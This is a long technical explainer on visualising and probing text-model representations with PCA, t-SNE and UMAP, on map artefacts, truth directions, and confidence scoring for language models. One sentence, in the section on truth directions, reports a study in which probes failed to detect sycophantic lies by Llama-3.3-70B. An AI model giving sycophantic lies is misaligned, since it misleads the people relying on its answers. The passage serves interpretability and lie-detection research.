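PCA has shown structure in text models since before the current generation. *Panorama des outils de visualisation pour l'explicabilité en apprentissage profond*, a French survey by Delaforge, Azé and colleagues (2023), describes an experiment in which a PCA plot of an LSTM's word representations separated singular from plural words, although the training data did not include that information.

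### t-SNE

A flat map can't keep all distances, so t-SNE (t-distributed stochastic neighbour embedding) gives priority to the short ones. It comes from van der Maaten and Hinton (2008), in *Visualizing Data using t-SNE*. The program first turns the distances from each text i into neighbour probabilities:

$$p_{j|i} = \frac{\exp(-\lVert x_i-x_j\rVert^2/2\sigma_i^2)}{\sum_{k\neq i}\exp(-\lVert x_i-x_k\rVert^2/2\sigma_i^2)}$$

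If a text has three others at distances 1, 2 and 3, and σ is 1, their probabilities are 0.81, 0.18 and 0.01. With σ = 2 they are 0.49, 0.33 and 0.18, so a larger σ gives more weight to distant texts. Users choose a perplexity, which is roughly the number of neighbours that count, and the program finds the σ that gives each text that perplexity. Perplexity is 2 to the power of the entropy of the probabilities, so in this example it is 1.7 for σ = 1 and 2.8 for σ = 2. For real data it is typically set between 5 and 50.

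The program then averages the two directions, $p_{ij} = (p_{j|i}+p_{i|j})/2n$, and defines a similar probability for the positions y on the map:

$$q_{ij} = \frac{(1+\lVert y_i-y_j\rVert^2)^{-1}}{\sum_{k\neq l}(1+\lVert y_k-y_l\rVert^2)^{-1}}$$

The second formula uses a Student t-distribution, which has heavier tails than the bell curve in the first, so it falls more slowly with distance. This makes up for the lack of space in a plane, where only three points can all be equally far from each other, compared with 11 in ten dimensions. If the map kept short distances exact, it would have no room for the many texts at a moderate distance, and they would crowd together in the middle. Heavier tails let the program put them further away. Before the division by the sum, a similarity of 0.8 corresponds to a distance of 0.67 on the bell curve (with σ = 1) and 0.5 on the map, so close pairs move closer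 together. A similarity of 0.05 corresponds to 2.45 on the bell curve and 4.36 on the map, so moderately distant pairs move apart.

Finally, the program starts from random positions and moves the dots step by step to reduce the Kullback-Leibler divergence, a measure of how far the q values are from the p values:

$$\text{KL} = \sum_{i\neq j} p_{ij}\log\frac{p_{ij}}{q_{ij}}$$

Two dots attract each other if p is larger than q and repel each other if p is smaller. The measure is asymmetric, so t-SNE puts far more weight on keeping neighbours together than on keeping dissimilar points apart. For example, a pair of neighbours drawn too far apart, with p = 0.1 and q = 0.01, adds 0.23 to the sum. If the values are swapped, so that two dissimilar points are drawn too close together, the pair adds −0.02, and the only penalty is that less probability remains for other pairs.

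Van der Maaten and Hinton tested the method on 6,000 images of handwritten digits, which they first reduced to 30 dimensions with PCA to save time and remove noise. At a perplexity of 40, the ten digits formed almost perfectly separate groups, even though the labels were used only to colour the points. A map can even separate classes better than the original data. With a variant of the method, a classifier that copies the label of the nearest neighbour misclassified 5.13% of the images using the map's coordinates and 5.75% using the original pixels.

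None of this helps with the four texts. The nearest neighbour of (4, 1) is (4, −1), which is 2 away and belongs to the other class. The other text in the same class as (4, 1) is 8 away. With σ² = 2, (4, −1) gets a probability of more than 0.999999 as the neighbour of (4, 1). Any method that relies on distances alone will mix the classes here, because the class contributes so little to the distances.

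### UMAP

McInnes, Healy and Melville (2018), in *UMAP*, build the map from a graph, a network of links between neighbouring texts. UMAP (uniform manifold approximation and projection) links each text to its k nearest neighbours and weights the links by distance:

$$w_{i\to j} = \exp\!\big(-(d_{ij}-\rho_i)/\sigma_i\big)$$

Here $\rho_i$ is the distance from text i to its nearest neighbour, so the link to that neighbour always has a weight of 1. The program sets $\sigma_i$ so that the k weights add up to log₂ k. With four neighbours at distances 1, 2, 3 and 4, the weights are 1, 0.54, 0.30 and 0.16. Distances of 10, 20, 30 and 40 give the same weights, so a tight group of near-identical reviews and a loose group of varied ones can look equally dense on the map.

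Two texts may weight the link between them differently. If one weight is 0.54 and the other 0.30, UMAP combines them as 0.54 + 0.30 − 0.54 × 0.30 = 0.68, as if they were the chances of two independent events and only one had to happen. It then looks for positions whose own link weights $v_{ij}$, computed from distances on the map, match the combined weights $w_{ij}$. The measure of mismatch is the cross-entropy, which up to a constant equals

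$$\sum_{i<j}\left[w_{ij}\log\frac{w_{ij}}{v_{ij}} + (1-w_{ij})\log\frac{1-w_{ij}}{1-v_{ij}}\right]$$

The first term pulls linked texts together and the second pushes unlinked texts apart. To save time, the program applies the push only to a random sample of pairs.

UMAP's two main settings are the number of neighbours, often 15, and the minimum distance between dots, often 0.1. More neighbours bring out larger structures. A smaller minimum distance packs each group more tightly, which mostly affects the look of the map. McInnes and colleagues write that UMAP is faster than t-SNE and "arguably" preserves more of the global structure, though the second claim is debatable.

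Both methods involve chance, so a developer should record the seed and draw the map more than once. Ning and colleagues fitted UMAP to 100,000 vectors and plotted a different 500,000. The separation between attention and MLP outputs appeared in every run, but in some runs on LLaMa, a few distant dots squeezed all the others into a small part of the picture. In one text, the outlier was a single vector out of 90,068, for the full stop after "Russian Pancakes". In another, there were 137 outliers, nearly all for a vertical bar. A full day of adjusting the settings did not fix the problem. Cropping the plot is a reasonable remedy if the caption mentions it.

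### Choosing a projection

| Projection | What it preserves best | When to choose it |
|---|---|---|
| PCA | Large distances and straight directions | For a first look, or to compare sets of texts on the same axes |
| t-SNE | Close neighbours | To find small groups among up to several thousand texts |
| UMAP | Close neighbours and perhaps some of the larger arrangement | For large collections |
| Supervised projection | A difference between given labels | To test whether the vectors contain a particular distinction |

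The choice of method also depends on the kind of pattern. GPT-2 adds a learned vector for each position in the text, and these vectors form a spiral. Ning and colleagues used PCA to show this spiral because UMAP doesn't preserve geometric shapes.

### Projections that use the labels

To check whether the representations separate two classes at all, a developer can look for a direction that separates them. The simplest candidate runs from the average vector of one class to that of the other. For the four texts, the averages are (0, 1) and (0, −1), so the direction is vertical and the texts' positions along it are 1, 1, −1 and −1. This direction separates the classes, although PCA ranked it last because it holds only 6% of the variance. Linear discriminant analysis improves on this method by also accounting for how much each class spreads out in each direction. Another option is to train a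 linear classifier on the representations, as in probing, and plot each text by its score.

With many dimensions and few texts, such a search succeeds even when there is nothing to find. Suppose that 100 vectors each consist of 768 random numbers, the size of a representation in the standard BERT, and that 50 of them are labelled "positive" at random and the other 50 "negative". If each number has a standard deviation of 1, the averages of the two classes will differ by about 0.2 in a typical dimension. Over 768 dimensions, this gives a distance of about √(768 × 2/50) ≈ 5.5 between the averages. When the vectors are plotted along the line between the averages, the classes form two groups about 5.5 standard deviations apart, with almost no overlap. A linear classifier can separate up to 769 such vectors perfectly, however they are labelled.

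The remedy is to find the direction on one set of texts and plot a different set. In the random example, new texts from the two classes would overlap. A second check is to shuffle the labels and repeat the search, which shows roughly how much separation to expect from chance. Readers also need to know whether a t-SNE or UMAP plot was made using the labels. The standard versions don't use them, but McInnes and colleagues mention semi-supervised UMAP as a possible extension.

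### Whose representations?

Everything so far applies to vectors that come from the model being explained. Many viewers start from plain text and compute the vectors with an external embedding model, which is convenient for exploring a dataset. But the positions on such a map, like neighbours found with an external model, give no information about the classifier. Colouring the dots by the classifier's predictions can show, for example, that it makes most of its errors on reviews of documentaries, but not how the classifier itself arranges the reviews.

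The Embedding Projector, part of the TensorBoard software, was released in 2016 and was long the best-known viewer. It plotted vectors using PCA, t-SNE or UMAP, and people could zoom in, inspect a point's neighbours and attach labels. It could also load saved copies of a model.

Apple's Embedding Atlas is a current successor that runs in a web browser. Ren, Hohman and colleagues (2025) demonstrate it in *Embedding Atlas* on 196,630 wine reviews. Charts beside the map show the wines' countries, prices and scores, and selecting a range in one chart filters all the other views. The tool automatically labels dense regions, draws contour lines around them and finds the nearest neighbours of any dot. On a laptop, it ran smoothly (60 frames per second) with up to 4 million dots.

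By default, the program computes text vectors with all-MiniLM-L6-v2, a small external embedding model, and projects them with UMAP, according to Apple's *Command Line Utility*. To explain a classifier, the developer has to supply the classifier's own vectors with "--vector", or finished coordinates with "--x" and "--y". Apple advises storing the vectors and coordinates with the data, because the default model may change and the same settings can give different results on different devices.

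Mantis, a viewer from MIT, likewise uses an external model unless the user supplies vectors or coordinates. A language model names each region from a sample of its texts. Mantis' *Embeddings and projection* tells users to treat these names as "a starting hypothesis" and to read the texts themselves.

### SemLa and EBBE-Text

Two research systems plot the classifier's own representations. *Visual Analytics for Fine-grained Text Classification Models and Datasets* (Battogtokh, Xing and colleagues, 2024) presents SemLa, which is for classifiers with dozens of similar labels. SemLa draws its map with t-SNE or UMAP, and pointing at a dot shows the text, its correct label and the model's prediction. Colours stand for groups of related labels, because a separate colour for each of 77 labels would be unreadable. The map also displays words that occur in only one area. A table lists the labels the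 model confuses most often, and a comparison mode shows two groups of texts, or two models, side by side.

Battogtokh and colleagues used this method on a BERT classifier for BANKING77, a collection of customers' questions to a bank. The model most often confused questions about getting a spare card with questions about a charge for topping up by card. The word "card" lay in the area where the two labels overlapped, and it was more common in texts that the model assigned to the top-up label than in texts that belonged there. They concluded that the model relied too much on "card". They then trained it further on top-up questions without the word and on questions containing the word from the labels that the model had confused with top-ups. Accuracy rose from 88.67% to 88.90%, compared with 88.77% after similar training that ignored the word.

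The diagnosis is plausible, but these gains amount to about seven and three questions out of the 3,080 in the test set. The researchers had also found the problem by studying the same questions, so the result is weak evidence that they used the map to identify the cause correctly.

EBBE-Text, from Delaforge, Azé and colleagues (2023), in *EBBE-Text*, handles classifiers with two labels and takes its horizontal axis from the classifier itself. The decision boundary is the set of representations for which both labels get the same logit. If β is the difference between the two labels' weights, the nearest point on the boundary to a representation z is

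$$u = z - \frac{\beta^{\top}z}{\lVert\beta\rVert^2}\,\beta$$

For the comedy review from the beginning, z is (2, 1, −1) and β is (1.1, 0.1, 0). The difference between the two logits is βᵀz, which is 2.3. Dividing this by the length of β gives the review's distance from the boundary, about 2.1. The closest point on the boundary is (−0.07, 0.81, −1). Because the third number of β is 0, two reviews that differ only in their third number are the same distance from the boundary, however far apart they are on a PCA map.

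EBBE-Text draws the classifier's decision boundary as a vertical line and places each text to its left or right, depending on the predicted label. The further a text is from the line, the more certain the prediction. Colour shows the correct label, so errors stand out as dots whose colour doesn't match their side. The horizontal axis is a supervised direction, but it can't be a chance finding, because the classifier uses it to choose the label. The vertical position is less meaningful. The program builds a UMAP graph of the texts and their boundary points, cuts it into small neighbourhoods and arranges each one so that linked texts are at similar heights. It also offers ordinary PCA, t-SNE and UMAP plots.

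Delaforge and colleagues examined one neighbourhood in a map of Amazon reviews and found that about half of the apparent errors had wrong labels or were hard even for people to judge. They also noticed a review that the classifier called negative, although it seemed positive except for a last remark that the product had never arrived. When they deleted the remark and ran the classifier again, the prediction changed to positive. The map led them to the review, but they learned what the prediction depended on by editing the text.

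## Telling real structure from distortion in a map

Two separate groups of dots may mean that the classifier distinguishes between two kinds of review, or the gap may only be a distortion from the projection. The table lists what a reader can safely conclude from each kind of map.

| What the reader sees | PCA | t-SNE or UMAP |
|---|---|---|
| Separate groups | The groups really differ, though groups that overlap may differ too | Dots in a group are probably close neighbours, but the groups may barely differ |
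| Distance between groups | The real distance is at least this large | No reliable meaning |
| Size or density of a group | Roughly right, in the directions shown | No reliable meaning |
| A gap | Real for these texts | Possibly an artefact |
| A curve | Possibly one gradual change drawn as an arc | Possibly torn apart or invented |

In *Stop Misusing t-SNE and UMAP for Visual Analytics*, Jeon, Park and colleagues (2026) make a similar division, based on earlier user studies and benchmarks. They recommend t-SNE and UMAP for finding neighbours, clusters and outliers. They recommend PCA or multidimensional scaling (an older method that tries to preserve all distances) for comparing distances, densities or class separation.

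### How t-SNE exaggerates clusters

In the earlier t-SNE example, three neighbours at distances 1, 2 and 3 had probabilities of 0.81, 0.18 and 0.01. Adding 100 to each squared distance changes the distances to 10.05, 10.20 and 10.44 but leaves the probabilities the same, because every exponential in the formula shrinks by the same factor, which cancels in the division. t-SNE therefore can't distinguish a text with one close neighbour from a text whose neighbours are all about equally far away. UMAP has a similar limitation. It subtracts the distance to the nearest neighbour, so adding the same amount to every distance leaves its links unchanged.

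Bergam, Snoeck and Verma (2025) use this property in *t-SNE Exaggerates Clusters, Provably* to prove that any clustered t-SNE map could also come from data with almost no clusters. They measure separation with the silhouette score. For a text whose average distance is a to its own cluster and b to the nearest other cluster, the score is (b − a) divided by the larger of a and b. With a = 10 and b = 40 it is 0.75, and with a = 39.0 and b = 39.4 it is 0.01. For a dataset of 2,638 cells, they built a second dataset with the same order of neighbours but far weaker clusters, and the two t-SNE maps looked essentially the same.

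Random data come close to this extreme. If each text is a list of 768 random numbers with a standard deviation of 1, about 95% of the distances between texts lie between 37 and 41. t-SNE discards what these distances have in common and magnifies the chance differences. At a low perplexity, a few texts that happen to be slightly closer together can form a clump. *t-viSNE* (2020), which presents a tool for inspecting t-SNE maps, mentions that random input can produce clusters but leaves the problem for future work. *Current best practices in single‐cell RNA‐seq analysis* warns biologists that the number of clusters can also change greatly with the perplexity.

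A map can also hide real clusters. Bergam and colleagues added one point at the centre of two real clusters, and the clusters disappeared from the map. In 768 dimensions, the centre is about 28 away from each text, while the texts are about 39 away from each other. The added point is therefore the nearest neighbour of every text, an extreme case of a hub.

They also prove that t-SNE can't draw one point extremely far from all the others, and in their experiments distant outliers often ended up inside a cluster. This conflicts with Jeon and colleagues' advice, based partly on a user study, to look for outliers with t-SNE. Perhaps t-SNE shows only mild outliers well. Either way, a developer can find outliers more reliably by computing distances between the full representations.

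### How PCA turns a gradual change into an arc

Suppose that five reviews range from mild to enthusiastic, and that each step switches on one more feature of the representation: (0, 0, 0, 0), (1, 0, 0, 0), (1, 1, 0, 0), (1, 1, 1, 0) and (1, 1, 1, 1). Only one thing changes, and it never turns back. These are their positions on a PCA map:

| Review | First component | Second component |
|---|---|---|
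| 1 | 0.97 | 0.44 |
| 2 | 0.60 | −0.17 |
| 3 | 0 | −0.54 |
| 4 | −0.60 | −0.17 |
| 5 | −0.97 | 0.44 |

The dots form an arc, and each dot's second coordinate is determined entirely by its first. The mildest and the most enthusiastic review have the same second coordinate, so a reader might label the second axis "extreme versus moderate" and mistake it for a separate concept that the model learned.

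With many texts in such a sequence, the first component is close to cos(πt), where t runs from 0 to 1 along the sequence, and the second is close to cos(2πt). Since cos(2πt) = 2cos²(πt) − 1, plotting the second against the first gives a parabola. The third component is close to cos(3πt), and later components have more and more turns. A developer who sees an arc can plot the second coordinate against the square of the first. If the dots lie almost on a straight line, the second axis probably adds no new information.

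An arc can be a real feature of a model's representations and still have no effect on its output. *Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear* (Engels, Michaud and colleagues, 2024) mentions earlier work in which a language model's representations of the numbers from 0 to 100 formed a U shape that had no causal role. Curves on t-SNE and UMAP maps are even less reliable, and *Interactive visualization of metric distortion in nonlinear data embeddings* lists non-existent trajectories among the known errors of these maps.

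### Trustworthiness and continuity

Two standard measures count how many neighbours a map gets wrong. Trustworthiness falls when the map places texts together that are not neighbours in the full space. Continuity falls when the map separates texts that are. For n texts and k neighbours each (with k less than n/2), the formulas are

$$T(k) = 1 - \frac{2}{nk(2n-3k-1)}\sum_{i}\sum_{j\in U_i}\big(r_{ij}-k\big)$$

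$$C(k) = 1 - \frac{2}{nk(2n-3k-1)}\sum_{i}\sum_{j\in V_i}\big(\hat r_{ij}-k\big)$$

$U_i$ contains the false neighbours of text i, which are among its k nearest texts on the map but not in the full space. $V_i$ contains the lost neighbours, which are among its k nearest texts in the full space but not on the map. The rank $r_{ij}$ is 1 if j is the nearest text to i in the full space, 2 if it is the second nearest, and so on, and $\hat r_{ij}$ is the corresponding rank on the map. Both measures are 1 for a map without false or lost neighbours.

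For example, let the seven days of the week lie evenly spaced on a circle, and let a map cut the circle open and lay it out as a line from Monday to Sunday. With k = 2, Monday's neighbours are Tuesday and Sunday on the circle but Tuesday and Wednesday on the line. Wednesday is third on the circle (tied with Saturday), so this false neighbour adds 3 − 2 = 1 to the first sum. Sunday is sixth on the line, so this lost neighbour adds 6 − 2 = 4 to the second. The same happens at the other end of the line, and the other five days keep their neighbours. The factor before the sums is 2/(7 × 2 × 7) = 1/49, which gives

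$$T(2) = 1 - \tfrac{2}{49} \approx 0.96, \qquad C(2) = 1 - \tfrac{8}{49} \approx 0.84$$

Continuity is lower because the map's main error is cutting the circle. If the map instead flattened the circle onto the diameter that passes through Monday, trustworthiness would drop because Wednesday and Saturday would fall on the same spot.

High values don't guarantee a useful map. When PCA reduces the four texts of the earlier example to one coordinate, both measures are 1 for k = 1, although the classes are completely mixed. The measures also use only ranks, so they can't detect exaggerated gaps. The impostor dataset would get the same scores as the original, because its neighbours are in the same order.

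### Checks before believing a pattern

A developer who sees a pattern in a map can run five checks, none of which takes much work:

- Redraw the map with several seeds and settings, for example t-SNE at perplexities of 5, 30 and 50. A group that appears in only one version is probably an artefact.
- Shuffle the labels. If 90% of a dot's neighbours share its label, and 50% do after shuffling, the colours match the positions far better than chance. If the projection used the labels, the developer has to compute it again after the shuffle.
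- Run the same texts through an untrained copy of the model. Groups that remain come from the wording of the texts or the design of the network, not from training.
- Compute distances in the full space. If the silhouette score there is 0.01, the wide gap on the map is the work of the projection.
- Try new texts, preferably from another source. Unlike PCA, standard t-SNE has to draw a new map for them.

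The last check matters because a dataset covers only a small part of what people write. For *An Interpretability Illusion for BERT* (2021), Bolukbasi, Pearce and colleagues read the sentences that most strongly activated individual neurons in BERT's final layer. A neuron's top sentences from one dataset often had something obvious in common, which suggested a meaning for the neuron, but its top sentences from another dataset suggested a different meaning.

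Bolukbasi and colleagues attribute the illusion partly to the geometry of BERT's representations and partly to the narrow range of text in common datasets. A direction may follow a concept in one dataset but not in another. The axes of a map are directions too, so an axis that separates praise from criticism in film reviews might separate something else in product reviews. Bolukbasi and colleagues advise repeating experiments on several datasets.

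### The dispute over t-SNE and UMAP

Most of the argument about these maps comes from biology, where each dot is a cell and its vector records the activity of thousands of genes. Chari and Pachter (2023), in *The specious art of single-cell genomics*, argue that reducing so many dimensions to two inevitably causes large distortions, and that the maps do more harm than good even in exploratory work. They built a program that forces any data into a chosen shape, such as an elephant. On two measures of how well a map preserves distances between and within classes, the elephant-shaped map scored about as well as t-SNE and UMAP, or better.

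In *The art of seeing the elephant in the room*, Lause, Berens and Kobak (2024) reproduced these results but objected that both measures concern distances, which t-SNE and UMAP don't try to preserve. They looked instead at each cell's 10 nearest neighbours, on three datasets. With t-SNE and UMAP, a cell's neighbours on the map predicted its type with more than 90% accuracy, compared with less than 62% for PCA and the elephant. But on every map, fewer than 40% of a cell's neighbours in the original data were still its neighbours. So t-SNE and UMAP usually replaced a cell's original neighbours with other cells of the same type.

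The two sides agree on some points. Lause and colleagues accept that the maps distort distances and advise against using them for quantitative analysis. They recommend using the maps to form hypotheses, which researchers should then test in the full data.

Lause and colleagues found that t-SNE and UMAP gave much higher silhouette scores than the original data. They see this as a sign that distances in so many dimensions may not be worth preserving, which is reasonable for a biologist who wants to find cell types. But a developer who wants to know how well a classifier separates its labels would get too favourable an answer.

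There is less evidence from text. *Low-dimensional embeddings of high-dimensional data* (2025) also defends two-dimensional maps for exploration, and one of its examples is a map of paper abstracts that revealed clusters of retracted papers. But this finding was about the papers, not about what a model had learned.

Jeon and colleagues reviewed 136 papers on visual data analysis and found that 75 used t-SNE and 31 used UMAP, often for tasks that neither method suits, such as comparing distances between clusters. About 44% of the papers gave no reason for their choice of projection. Three of the 12 practitioners they interviewed said they used UMAP because reviewers might criticise a less familiar method. Switching to PCA would not by itself solve the problem, since about half of its uses were also unsuitable.

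### Present, readable or used

Even if a pattern passes every check, it is evidence only that the structure is present in the representations. Separate evidence is needed to show that a classifier can extract some information from them, or that the model uses this information to produce its output. People often claim that the model uses the information when they only have evidence that the structure is present.

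The comedy review from the beginning shows how a representation can contain information that doesn't affect the model's prediction. Its representation was (2, 1, −1), and the third number had the same weight, 0.2, for both labels. Suppose this number records whether a review is about a comedy. A map could then show two clear groups, and a small classifier could identify the topic perfectly. Yet changing the number from −1 to 5 raises both logits equally and leaves the probability of "positive" at 0.91. The model does use the first number, since changing it from 2 to 0 lowers that probability to 0.52.

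Successful readout can also reveal little about the model, because the answer may be recoverable from the text alone. *How High Is 0.6?* (Garg, 2026) compares published results with a baseline that uses only the words or letters of the input. One study read users' age, gender, education and economic status from the representations of Llama-2-Chat with 94% to 98% accuracy. The baseline reached 92% to 98% on the same conversations, which were role-plays meant to reveal these attributes.

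Testing whether the model uses a pattern requires an intervention:

1. Find the direction on one set of texts, for example from the average representation of one class to that of the other.
2. Run the model on a different text and pause at the chosen layer.
3. Add the direction to the representation, scaled to the distance between the two averages, and let the remaining layers finish.
4. See whether the output changes as expected, and whether a random direction of the same length changes it less.

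A large shift can push the representation into a region that no real text reaches, where the output may change for reasons unrelated to the pattern. Researchers also disagree about what a successful intervention proves. Makelov and colleagues argued in 2023 that an intervention can succeed through a pathway that the model doesn't normally use. In *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments* (2024), Wu, Geiger and colleagues answer that by this standard even sensible explanations would count as illusions. They attribute the cases found in practice to the way Makelov and colleagues trained and evaluated their interventions.

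### True and false statements

In *The Geometry of Truth*, Marks and Tegmark (2023) applied all of this to simple statements such as "The city of Paris is in France". They used PCA to map the representations at the full stop in Llama 2 models with 7, 13 and 70 billion weights. In the two larger models, true and false statements formed separate groups, although PCA used no labels.

The direction from false to true statements varied, however. In the early layers of the 13-billion-parameter model, statements about cities and their negations with "not" had opposite directions. The two directions were at right angles in a middle layer and the same in later layers. Marks and Tegmark suggest that the early layers represent something like close association. "Paris" and "France" are closely associated in both the plain statement, which is true, and its negation, which is false.

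They then tested whether the models use these directions. The model read two Spanish translations marked as true or false and had to judge a third. The researchers shifted its representation along a direction found on other kinds of statements. An effect of 0 means that the shift did nothing, and 1 means that the model judged false statements as it normally judges true ones, or the reverse. For example, if the probability of "true" minus that of "false" averages −0.8 for false statements and 0.8 for true ones, a shift that raises the first figure to 0.56 has an effect of 1.36/1.6 = 0.85. These are some of the results for the 13-billion model:

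| Statements used to find the direction | Method | False made true | True made false |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cities, with and without "not" | Difference of averages | 0.85 | 0.97 |
| Cities, with and without "not" | Logistic regression | 0.33 | 0.52 |
| Numbers, "larger" and "smaller" | Difference of averages | 0.26 | 0.53 |
| Numbers, "larger" and "smaller" | Logistic regression | 0.07 | 0.13 |
| Likely and unlikely text | Difference of averages | 0.70 | 0.54 |

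The fourth row is the best evidence that a model does not necessarily use information that can be read from it. That direction labelled more than 95% of the Spanish translations correctly, but shifting along it had almost no effect. In the 70-billion-parameter model, all the truth directions had effects of at least 0.54.

The last row shows that an intervention can prove that a direction affects the model's verdicts without proving that it represents truth. The direction in that row came from text that was neither true nor false, only likely or unlikely, yet it changed the verdicts considerably. Marks and Tegmark point out that true translations are also much more probable to the model than false ones.

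Later work partly confirms the finding. In Garg's comparison, the text-only baseline got up to 99% of the number statements right, so results within that dataset mean little. But the baseline fell to 49%, which is chance, when trained on numbers and tested on translations, while the published classifiers reached 97%. *Probing the Geometry of Truth* (2025) found that directions from simple statements also work on logical combinations and question answering, though only in more capable models. It did not test whether the models use these directions. To study why such a direction exists, Ravfogel, Yehudai and colleagues (2025), in *Emergence of Linear Truth Encodings in Language Models*, trained a tiny model on data in which true statements tend to appear with other true ones. Telling true from false helps to predict the next words in such data, and the model learned to separate true statements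 from false ones.

Other studies found that the direction is not universal. *The Geometries of Truth Are Orthogonal Across Tasks* (2025) reports that it transfers among collections of factual questions but usually not to other tasks. In *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs*, Poulis, Crovella and Terzi (2026) examined every layer of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. Directions found in layers 4 to 10 using plain statements about cities separated the true ones from the false ones almost perfectly, but got nearly all the negated statements backwards. For arithmetic and for counting items in a list, a usable direction appeared only in later layers. A map of a single layer could therefore mislead in either case.

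The direction is also poor at detecting lies in kinds of statements it wasn't derived from. *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis* (2026) reports that in Llama-3.3-70B, directions that worked across five types of truth failed to detect sycophantic lies. But a direction trained on all the types of data together worked on all of them.

### Days of the week

Engels and colleagues found that several language models arrange the days of the week in order around a circle. In GPT-2, the circle appears in the second and third principal components, so an ordinary map of the first two would not show it.

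Mistral 7B correctly answered 31 of 49 questions such as "Which day is two days from Monday?", and Llama 3 8B answered 29. GPT-2 also has the circle but got only 8 right, about as many as by guessing, so a model can contain the structure without being able to use it for the task.

In the two larger models, the researchers replaced the position on the circle with that of another day and set the rest of the representation to its average. In the early layers, this changed the answer almost as much as replacing the whole representation. At layer 8 of Mistral, the logit of the new day's answer was on average 2.58 higher than that of the original answer, which corresponds to about 13 times the probability. This is strong evidence that the model uses the circle to identify which day the question is about.

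The model doesn't necessarily find the answer by moving around the circle. Feucht, Haklay and colleagues (2026), in *Arithmetic in the Wild*, found that Llama-3.1-8B uses ordinary addition. For "six months after August", it adds 6 and 8 to get 14, then converts 14 to February. When they copied the relevant part of the representation from "6+8=" into a question about months, the model tended to answer "February". Copying in the other direction made it complete a sum with 14 (or sometimes 114). The sum appears at layer 18, but the circle for the answer can't be found reliably until layers 22 to 25.

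Readers can also misinterpret the space between the days. Engels and colleagues saw that "very early on Monday" lies slightly towards Sunday and "very late" towards Tuesday, and concluded that the circle represents time continuously. Gupta, Fruengel and Heimersheim (2026), in *Spokes, not a Ring*, found the same shifts in Llama-3.1-8B, but they were small. Clock times moved a day by at most 6.3 degrees, while neighbouring days are 44 to 60 degrees apart. Phrases unrelated to time, such as "very rainy", moved a day about as far. In 32,799 excerpts from the web, the days formed seven separate clusters after the researchers removed the effect of the preceding words.

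Gupta and colleagues also ran the intervention test on prompts such as "The train leaves on Wednesday at around". Shifting the representation halfway to the next day on the circle changed the predicted time by less than 0.02 hours. A shift of the same length along a direction from late to early times made the prediction 1.8 hours earlier, and the opposite shift made it 1.1 hours later. That direction lies outside the plane of the circle, so a map of the circle would not show it.

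## Computing and calibrating a confidence score

A confidence score takes less work than an influence score or a map, because the model has often computed the necessary numbers already. But there are many ways to get one, and they can give very different scores for the same answer.

### Scores from a classifier

The most common score is the highest softmax probability, which is 0.91 for the comedy review. Another is the margin, the highest probability minus the second highest (0.91 − 0.09 = 0.82). Neither takes any extra computation. With two labels, both scores put the reviews in the same order, but with three or more, the margin also shows how close the second label came to the first. For example, probabilities of 0.50, 0.45 and 0.05 give a margin of 0.05, while 0.50, 0.25 and 0.25 give a margin of 0.25, even though the highest probability is the same. The margin doesn't estimate the chance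 that the prediction is right, so it is useful only for ranking.

A developer who has the training data can also use the conformity score, the share of the nearest training examples that belong to the predicted class.

### Scores from a language model

For a language model, multiplying the probabilities of the answer's m tokens gives the probability of the whole answer w to a question x:

$$p(w\mid x)=\prod_{t=1}^{m}p(w_t\mid x,w_1,\dots,w_{t-1})$$

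This product penalises long answers. If every token has a probability of 0.9, an answer of 5 tokens gets 0.59 and an answer of 20 tokens gets 0.12. The usual remedy is the geometric mean (the m-th root of the product), which is 0.9 for both. But averaging can hide a low probability on the one token that matters. If nine tokens have a probability of 0.99 and the tenth, a year, has 0.2, the product is 0.18 but the geometric mean is 0.84.

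Token probabilities also depend on the wording, so "Paris" and "It's Paris" split the probability between them. They are too high when the model reasons in writing before it answers, because once it has written that the answer must be C, the token "C" is almost certain to follow. Michael, BenShushan and colleagues (2026) planned to measure the calibration of token probabilities in *Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models* but ran into this problem.

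A follow-up question avoids the length problem. The program shows the model the question and the proposed answer, asks whether the answer is true, and reads the probabilities of the next token:

$$\text{score} = \frac{p(\text{True})}{p(\text{True}) + p(\text{False})}$$

If "True" has a probability of 0.6 and "False" 0.2, with the rest on other tokens, the score is 0.75.

A developer without access to token probabilities can ask the model to state its confidence as a percentage. *ConfidenceBench* (ffrench-Constant, Yang and colleagues, 2026) asked for a whole number from 0 to 100 and explained in the prompt that 25 meant a random guess among the four options. This adds only a few tokens to the answer, but models tend to give round numbers, as people do. In one test by Michael and colleagues, 91.4% of the percentages from ordinary chat models were multiples of 5, compared with 61.1% for reasoning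 models, which work through a problem at length before answering.

Agreement among repeated samples can also serve as a confidence score. If the model answers the same question ten times and seven of the answers agree, the score is 0.7. This requires generating ten answers instead of one, and the score is still imprecise, with a standard error of about 0.14.

Counting agreement is easy for multiple-choice questions but not for free text, where two answers can differ in wording and mean the same. Semantic entropy therefore groups the samples by meaning first. Usually a second model checks whether two answers imply each other, and if they do, they go into the same group. If $p_g$ is the share of samples in group g, then

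$$H = -\sum_g p_g \ln p_g$$

Suppose the ten samples are "Paris" four times, "It's Paris" three times, "The capital is Paris" once and "Lyon" twice. Treating each wording as a separate answer gives an entropy of 1.28. Grouping the samples by meaning leaves eight for Paris and two for Lyon, which lowers the entropy to 0.50. It would be 0 if all ten had the same meaning and 2.30 if each had a different one. Semantic entropy is not a probability, so a developer needs a set of answers already marked right or wrong to convert it into one.

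| Score | Extra cost | Token probabilities needed? |
|---|---|---|
| Probability of the answer's tokens | None | Yes |
| Probability of "True" | One more pass and one token | Yes |
| Stated percentage | A few tokens | No |
| Agreement among k samples | k − 1 more answers | No |
| Semantic entropy of k samples | k − 1 more answers, and comparisons between them | No |

### What commercial interfaces allow

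A developer who runs an open-weight model can compute all of these scores. Companies that sell access to a model often withhold the token probabilities. According to OpenAI's *Changelog*, GPT-6 Astra, released in September 2026 as the company's most capable model, doesn't return them. Developers can still collect repeated samples from it, but they can't set the sampling temperature to control how varied the samples are.

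Access was already patchy for older models. OpenAI's reference page *Create chat completion*, which lists models up to GPT-5.4, describes options for returning token probabilities and up to 128 answers per request, but warns that support varies, particularly for reasoning models. On OpenAI's forum, a user reported in *GPT-5.1/5.2* that these two models returned token probabilities only with reasoning switched off, and not when the answer had to follow a fixed format. The user wanted the probabilities as a confidence signal for classification, where a fixed format is especially convenient.

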